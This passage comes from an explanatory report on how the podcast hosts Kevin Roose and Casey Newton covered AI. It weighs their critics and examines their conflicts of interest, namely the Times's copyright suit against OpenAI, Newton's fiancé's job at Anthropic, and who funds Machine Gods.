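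Read also doubted that insiders were good guides, since they had been hinting at imminent breakthroughs for years. He used AI tools himself to transcribe audio, and he wrote that their output had become much more reliable since 2022. But he also thought there was growing evidence that progress had slowed, and the insiders turned out to know better than he did about that.

Roose's AGI column drew on outside researchers as well as executives, and some of his best sources inside the companies were at odds with their employers, like the OpenAI staff whose open letter he reported in 2024. He was not simply serving the companies when he gave space to their dissidents. Yet even a frightening warning makes a product look powerful to investors, and an accurate prediction can help a company raise money just as a false one can. Read's objection therefore still holds despite the progress of 2026. Roose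 could easily have written about particular abilities and dates instead of AGI, which would have made his claims easier for readers to check.

Other critics point to Roose's record. Ed Zitron was attacking him before ChatGPT existed. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, calls Zitron the most widely cited AI skeptic he has seen. *The Emperor's New Blockchain*, a post in Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, criticized Roose's 14,000-word "latecomer's guide to crypto" for the Times as long, poorly sourced and irresponsibly optimistic. Zitron has commercial ties of his own. Longreads (2025), recommending a Wired profile of him, noted that he still worked as a publicist for mostly technology clients, including some in AI.

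Defector's *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose* argues from the crypto episode that Roose bets on whichever rich and powerful people he expects to win, and believes their victory will vindicate him. Nobody can test this claim about his private motives, and he would have written much the same columns if he had found the evidence convincing. The crypto guide is a good reason to check the claims he is enthusiastic about, but it is not evidence of whether AI works.

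### Future catastrophe and present harm

AI-ethics writers have long argued that talk of human extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. In the interview with Gillon and Figueroa, Bender gave the example of Hinton, who said his worries were more existential than those of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Both researchers lost their jobs at Google after raising concerns about bias and other harms. Bender also criticized Senator Chuck Schumer's AI forums, one of which was about the probability of doom, when researchers had already spent a decade documenting discrimination by automated systems. She was talking about scientists, journalists and lawmakers in general, and did not accuse Roose of this.

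The charge does not fit Roose well. He covered deepfakes early, and his column on Sewell Setzer III's death concerned a chatbot that was already on the market. His AGI column began with superhuman machines but went on to ordinary harms, warning that many people would notice powerful AI only when it took their job or caught them in a scam. But judging whether he gave present harms enough space would require counting his columns and episodes by subject.

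Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, made a different objection in *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, a Disconnect essay about Newton. Marx credits Newton with not telling people to ignore today's problems, but argues that accepting superintelligence as a real prospect leads to regulation that suits the industry. According to Marx, this is why Altman promoted the idea when lawmakers took an interest in ChatGPT. That may have been true in 2023, but by March 2025 Roose was reporting that some technology leaders feared talk of AGI would bring overly aggressive regulation. The industry had no single interest in the subject, so neither Newton nor Roose could serve it just by discussing catastrophe.

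### "Fake and sucks" and AI realism

The hosts have mostly replied to their critics by arguing about what AI can do. Roose wrote on Bluesky that nobody can be a serious critic of AI while "in denial about how useful it is". Defector answered that hardly anyone denies AI has uses, and that Roose was treating critics of much larger claims as if they denied this.

Newton had gone further in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, a December 2024 Platformer essay written after a conference in Berkeley on AI's future. He divided critics into those who think AI "is fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous", and joined the second camp. As evidence that AI was real, he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the industry's spending and recent applications, from detecting tuberculosis in a patient's voice to piecing together the epic of Gilgamesh. He wrote that skeptics were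 "staring at the floor" of AI's abilities while engineers raised the ceiling. By his account, Marcus had mocked GPT-2's arithmetic and GPT-3's reasoning, and GPT-4 then got the same questions right.

The essay presented Marcus as the main representative of the first camp, and he replied the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He agreed that society should prepare for dangerous AI immediately, even if there was only a 5 percent chance that he was wrong about its limits. But he had told Newton by email that AGI would come, though not soon and not from language models alone. He argued that passing a published test proves little, since a new model may have trained on the answers and still fail on slight variations. He also argued that a stupid system can still be dangerous when people use it for propaganda or to screen job applicants.

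Marcus is right that Newton misdescribed him, and Newton partly admitted it when he wrote in the essay that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly". Others also rejected Newton's two camps. Karpf argued in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that the technology is real and the hype is manufactured. The education writer Benjamin Riley counted at least nine kinds of skeptic and listed Willison among the technical ones, a label Willison (2024) thought suited him. Marx recalled that Newton had said he deeply regretted keeping an open mind about crypto. Still, Newton's forecast was better than his description of the skeptics, since engineers did keep improving what AI could do.

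When the hosts launched Machine Gods, they called their position AI realism. In *Introducing Machine Gods*, Newton and Roose (2026) define it as a middle course between skeptics, such as Marcus and Bender, and accelerationists, who want government to spread the technology as fast as possible. They promise to take warnings of catastrophe seriously and to leave room for excitement, for example about software that solves decades-old mathematics problems in an afternoon. They also list worries about lost jobs, deepfakes, data centers and chatbots that may harm children, so their approach does not depend on ignoring present harms.

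Newton and Roose's account of the skeptics is still too simple. They describe Marcus and Bender as starting from the flaws that will keep language models from superintelligence. That is roughly Marcus's view, but Bender told Gillon and Figueroa that she cares about how people use ChatGPT and whether it suits the task, not whether it can reason. Newton and Roose add that both extremes reflect self-interest: investors dislike regulation that could cost them money, and an academic who has spent a career arguing for other approaches to AI may worry that the industry chose the wrong one. Defector explains Roose's coverage by his motives in the same way. Both explanations are weak because a scholar with a rival theory or a reporter with good access can still be right about a model's limits or progress.

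## How did the Times's lawsuit and other ties complicate the coverage?

Roose and Newton had two obvious conflicts of interest. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, so Roose spent his last two and a half years at the paper covering companies his employer was suing. In January 2025, Newton's boyfriend, now his fiancé, went to work for Anthropic. The hosts disclosed both ties, and nobody appears to have shown that either one changed a story. But the lawsuit did keep them from questioning OpenAI's chief executive about copyright when he brought it up.

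### What the Times wants from OpenAI and Microsoft

The Times alleges that the two companies copied millions of its articles without permission and used them to build chatbots that now compete with it for readers. It seeks damages, and CBS News reported that the newspapers in the case also want the companies to stop training on their stories. In March 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed some claims but let most proceed. The case now includes similar suits by a group of regional newspapers, the digital publisher Ziff Davis and two nonprofit newsrooms.

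OpenAI and Microsoft rely mainly on fair use, a rule in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it gives the material a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

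On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on questions where the important facts aren't in dispute. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 that repeated an article's text word for word. The publishers focus on earlier copying, when the companies gathered articles and trained models on them. For example, OpenAI had obtained more than 1.8 million Times articles under a license that allowed only noncommercial research and education.

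The two sides also disagree about harm. An economist working for OpenAI found that people who started using ChatGPT did not visit the publishers' websites any less. The publishers reply that the law also requires the companies to prove they did not harm potential markets. OpenAI cites two California rulings from June 2025 for Anthropic and Meta against book authors. The Times answers that those authors never showed that AI output competed with their work, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). Axios discloses in the article that it has a licensing agreement with OpenAI.

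The Justice Department backed the defendants in early September. In its brief, the United States (2026) warned that misreading fair use would hold back scientific progress, and cited an OpenAI model's solution to a geometry problem. The publishers filed their opposition in October, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Stein had not ruled as of November 2, and no decision appears to have followed by early December. Any trial would probably be in 2027.

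The Times is suing over 6,030,928 articles, and federal law normally sets minimum damages of $750 for each infringed work. If the court found that the companies had infringed every article, they would owe the Times at least about $4.5 billion, more than it earns in a year. If the court counted each daily issue as one work instead, the minimum would fall below $30 million, which is why the publishers have asked Stein to count by article. Any actual award could differ from these figures, because the Times may fail to prove much of its case and courts can award far more than the minimum.

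The Times is willing to sell its work to AI companies. It made its first such deal in May 2025, when it agreed to let Amazon use its articles, recipes and sports coverage, according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025). Amazon pays $20 million to $25 million a year, according to To Vima's *Amazon to Pay New York Times at Least $20 Million a Year*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal. A victory over OpenAI would therefore also help the Times charge other companies more.

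### The suit comes up on stage

Roose had no part in the lawsuit. Times articles about OpenAI routinely noted the suit, and the hosts disclosed it on the podcast. At the first Hard Fork Live, in June 2025, Roose told the audience, "I work for the New York Times Company, which is suing" OpenAI and Microsoft over alleged copyright violations in training language models. He then asked whether he had got that right, according to a transcript of Hard Fork.

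Sam Altman was a guest that night with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. The hosts had planned to introduce them with a few minutes of banter, in which Roose would say he wasn't involved in the suit and couldn't talk about it, but Altman and Lightcap walked on before he could. Altman asked whether the hosts were going to discuss "where you sue us because you don't like user privacy". He meant the paper's demand that OpenAI preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted.

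Roose replied that he and Newton were just journalists. Altman asked what he thought of the company's position, and Roose said, "Are you trying to get me fired, Sam?" When Altman kept pressing, Roose suggested that people read the filings and decide for themselves. Newton pointed out that he was an independent contractor. After Altman explained his complaint about privacy, Roose said it must be hard when other people use your data against your wishes, but "I don't know what that's like personally."

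The joke went over well, but it also summed up the Times's case against OpenAI in one sentence, and the man who made it had just declined to give an opinion. Altman apologized by email that night. In Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, Newton described the confrontation as an attempt to rattle the hosts and thought it revealed something about how Altman used power. He also wrote that "it stands to reason" the Times would want to see ChatGPT's output, since the case depended partly on whether the chatbot reproduced articles.

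A magistrate judge later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized conversations. OpenAI fought that demand too, but in its defense it now cites its expert's count of 24 copied passages, which was based on those conversations.

The exchange also shows how the suit limited the podcast. How OpenAI got its training data was one of the most important questions about the company, and Altman was on stage in a combative mood. Roose and Newton changed the subject, but an interviewer from another outlet could have asked him why OpenAI had not paid for the articles.

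### Did the suit affect Roose's reporting?

The suit gave Roose a reason to be hard on OpenAI and Microsoft, because his employer would gain if they lost, but his critics mostly accuse him of being too easy on them. He was enthusiastic about AI before the suit, so the suit isn't needed to explain his enthusiasm, though he may have gone easy on the companies to avoid looking like a mouthpiece for the paper's lawyers.

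Either side in court could have quoted Roose's optimistic columns, because praise for AI's abilities doesn't clearly help one side over the other. If a chatbot is good enough to replace a newspaper, the Times can more easily argue that OpenAI is taking its market. But the Justice Department cited AI's achievements as a reason to protect training.

The lawsuit could not have influenced Roose's conversation with Sydney, the most damaging thing he published about Microsoft's AI, because it appeared ten months before the Times sued. His 2024 article on OpenAI's dissenting employees came after the suit, so a skeptical reader could reasonably wonder whether the suit influenced it, though the employees had organized their protest themselves.

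### Newton and Anthropic

Newton's tie was more personal because his partner is a software engineer at Anthropic. In Platformer's *Ethics policy*, last updated in February 2026, he writes that his partner applied for the job independently of him and that the company didn't know about their relationship when it considered the application. His partner does not share confidential information with him or act as a source. They live together and split household expenses but otherwise keep their finances separate. They got engaged in February 2026.

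Newton links to this policy at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry, even if he never mentions Anthropic. For example, *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, a Platformer column about the writing assistant, carries the notice "This is a column about AI. My fiancé works at Anthropic."

The policy is unusually thorough, but Newton doesn't mention whether his fiancé has shares in Anthropic, and AI companies commonly pay engineers partly in shares. Keeping separate finances limits Newton's own interest in Anthropic's success, but a couple about to marry would still care about each other's wealth.

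Gary Marcus brought up Newton's partner's job at Anthropic when he criticized the hosts' interview with the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which took place weeks after the partner started work there. The tie was fair to mention, but a soft interview isn't good evidence that it mattered, because Marcus and other critics made the same complaint about Roose, who had no partner at Anthropic, and about interviews with guests from other companies.

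One would expect the relationship to make Newton kinder to Anthropic and harder on OpenAI, its main rival. It might also make him take AI risk more seriously, because Anthropic's leaders warn about catastrophe more than most competitors do. His partner's job doesn't explain how he came to his views, since he published his essay attacking AI skepticism in December 2024, the month before his partner started. But it could make those views harder to give up.

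The two ties compounded each other in coverage of OpenAI, because Roose's employer was suing the company and Newton's partner worked for its rival Anthropic. On copyright, however, the Times and Anthropic had opposing interests. The Times needs the court to reject OpenAI's fair-use defense, while Anthropic relied on the same defense in its own case. In the week of the Altman interview, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, and Newton covered the ruling in Platformer. He also reported that Alsup had refused to excuse the company's more than 7 million pirated copies. He summed up Alsup's answer to authors who feared competition from AI as "too bad", and noted that another judge had criticized it. Newton therefore included details unfavorable to Anthropic, but a single news item isn't enough to judge whether he was fair to the company over two years.

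### What disclosure can do

Disclosures help listeners decide which claims to treat with more care. Someone who hears that Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic can seek a second opinion on the company's latest model. But listeners can't correct for a host's bias, because a disclosure doesn't show whether there is any or how large it is. They also can't tell which questions the host decided not to ask.

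The hosts made a running joke of their disclosures. At the live show, Newton asked, "Who's excited to hear the disclosures?" and said he was proud to report that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic. The jokes probably helped listeners remember the ties, but they also made a conflict of interest seem like a charming part of the show. The hosts didn't mention the Amazon license that night, although the Times had announced it less than a month earlier. The omission mattered less in an interview with OpenAI, but it meant the audience heard that the Times was suing AI companies over its articles without learning that it was also licensing articles to one.

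Stepping aside would have been a stronger remedy for Newton than for Roose. Newton could have left interviews with Anthropic's executives to his co-host. If Roose had stopped covering OpenAI, any colleague who took over would have had the same employer, and the paper could not reasonably stop covering the most prominent AI company. A researcher could test whether the ties mattered by having readers who didn't know the dates rate how the hosts treated Anthropic and OpenAI, then comparing the ratings from before and after January 2025. No one appears to have tried this.

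### Who pays for Machine Gods

Roose's departure ended his tie to the lawsuit, but the hosts' new company has financial ties too. Machine Gods plans to earn money from advertising, live events and merchandise. According to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR*, it also has funding from Emerson Collective, the Hewlett Foundation and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The hosts promise that these funders "will have no influence on our editorial decisions". NPR didn't mention the funders when it announced the show in September.

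Tarbell has attracted the most criticism. It pays for articles about AI and places reporters in newsrooms for up to two years. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile and openly partisan newsletter article, says much of Tarbell's money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and is a major funder of work on AI risk. Dossier also says Moskovitz is a large shareholder in Anthropic. If so, the podcast would have a second, more distant connection to the company.

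Tarbell keeps donors away from its grant decisions and doesn't review stories before publication. Dossier replies that an organization that chooses which journalists to pay doesn't need to edit them. This is a good argument, and it applies to Machine Gods even if the hosts keep their promise. Roose and Newton took AI risk seriously long before this funding, so the money probably didn't change their minds. But it does help them reach more people than journalists who disagree with them and have no such backer. Dossier goes too far when it treats every article expressing worry about AI as bought, since the evidence can also worry reporters.

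Emerson Collective, Laurene Powell Jobs's investment and philanthropic company, bought a majority stake in The Atlantic in 2017. If it still has that stake, one of the podcast's backers also controls the magazine Roose now writes for. The Atlantic and Vox Media each signed a licensing agreement with OpenAI on the same day in May 2024. Newton holds stock options in Vox Media from his years at The Verge. If The Atlantic's agreement is still in force, Roose has moved from a publisher that is suing OpenAI to one of its business partners.
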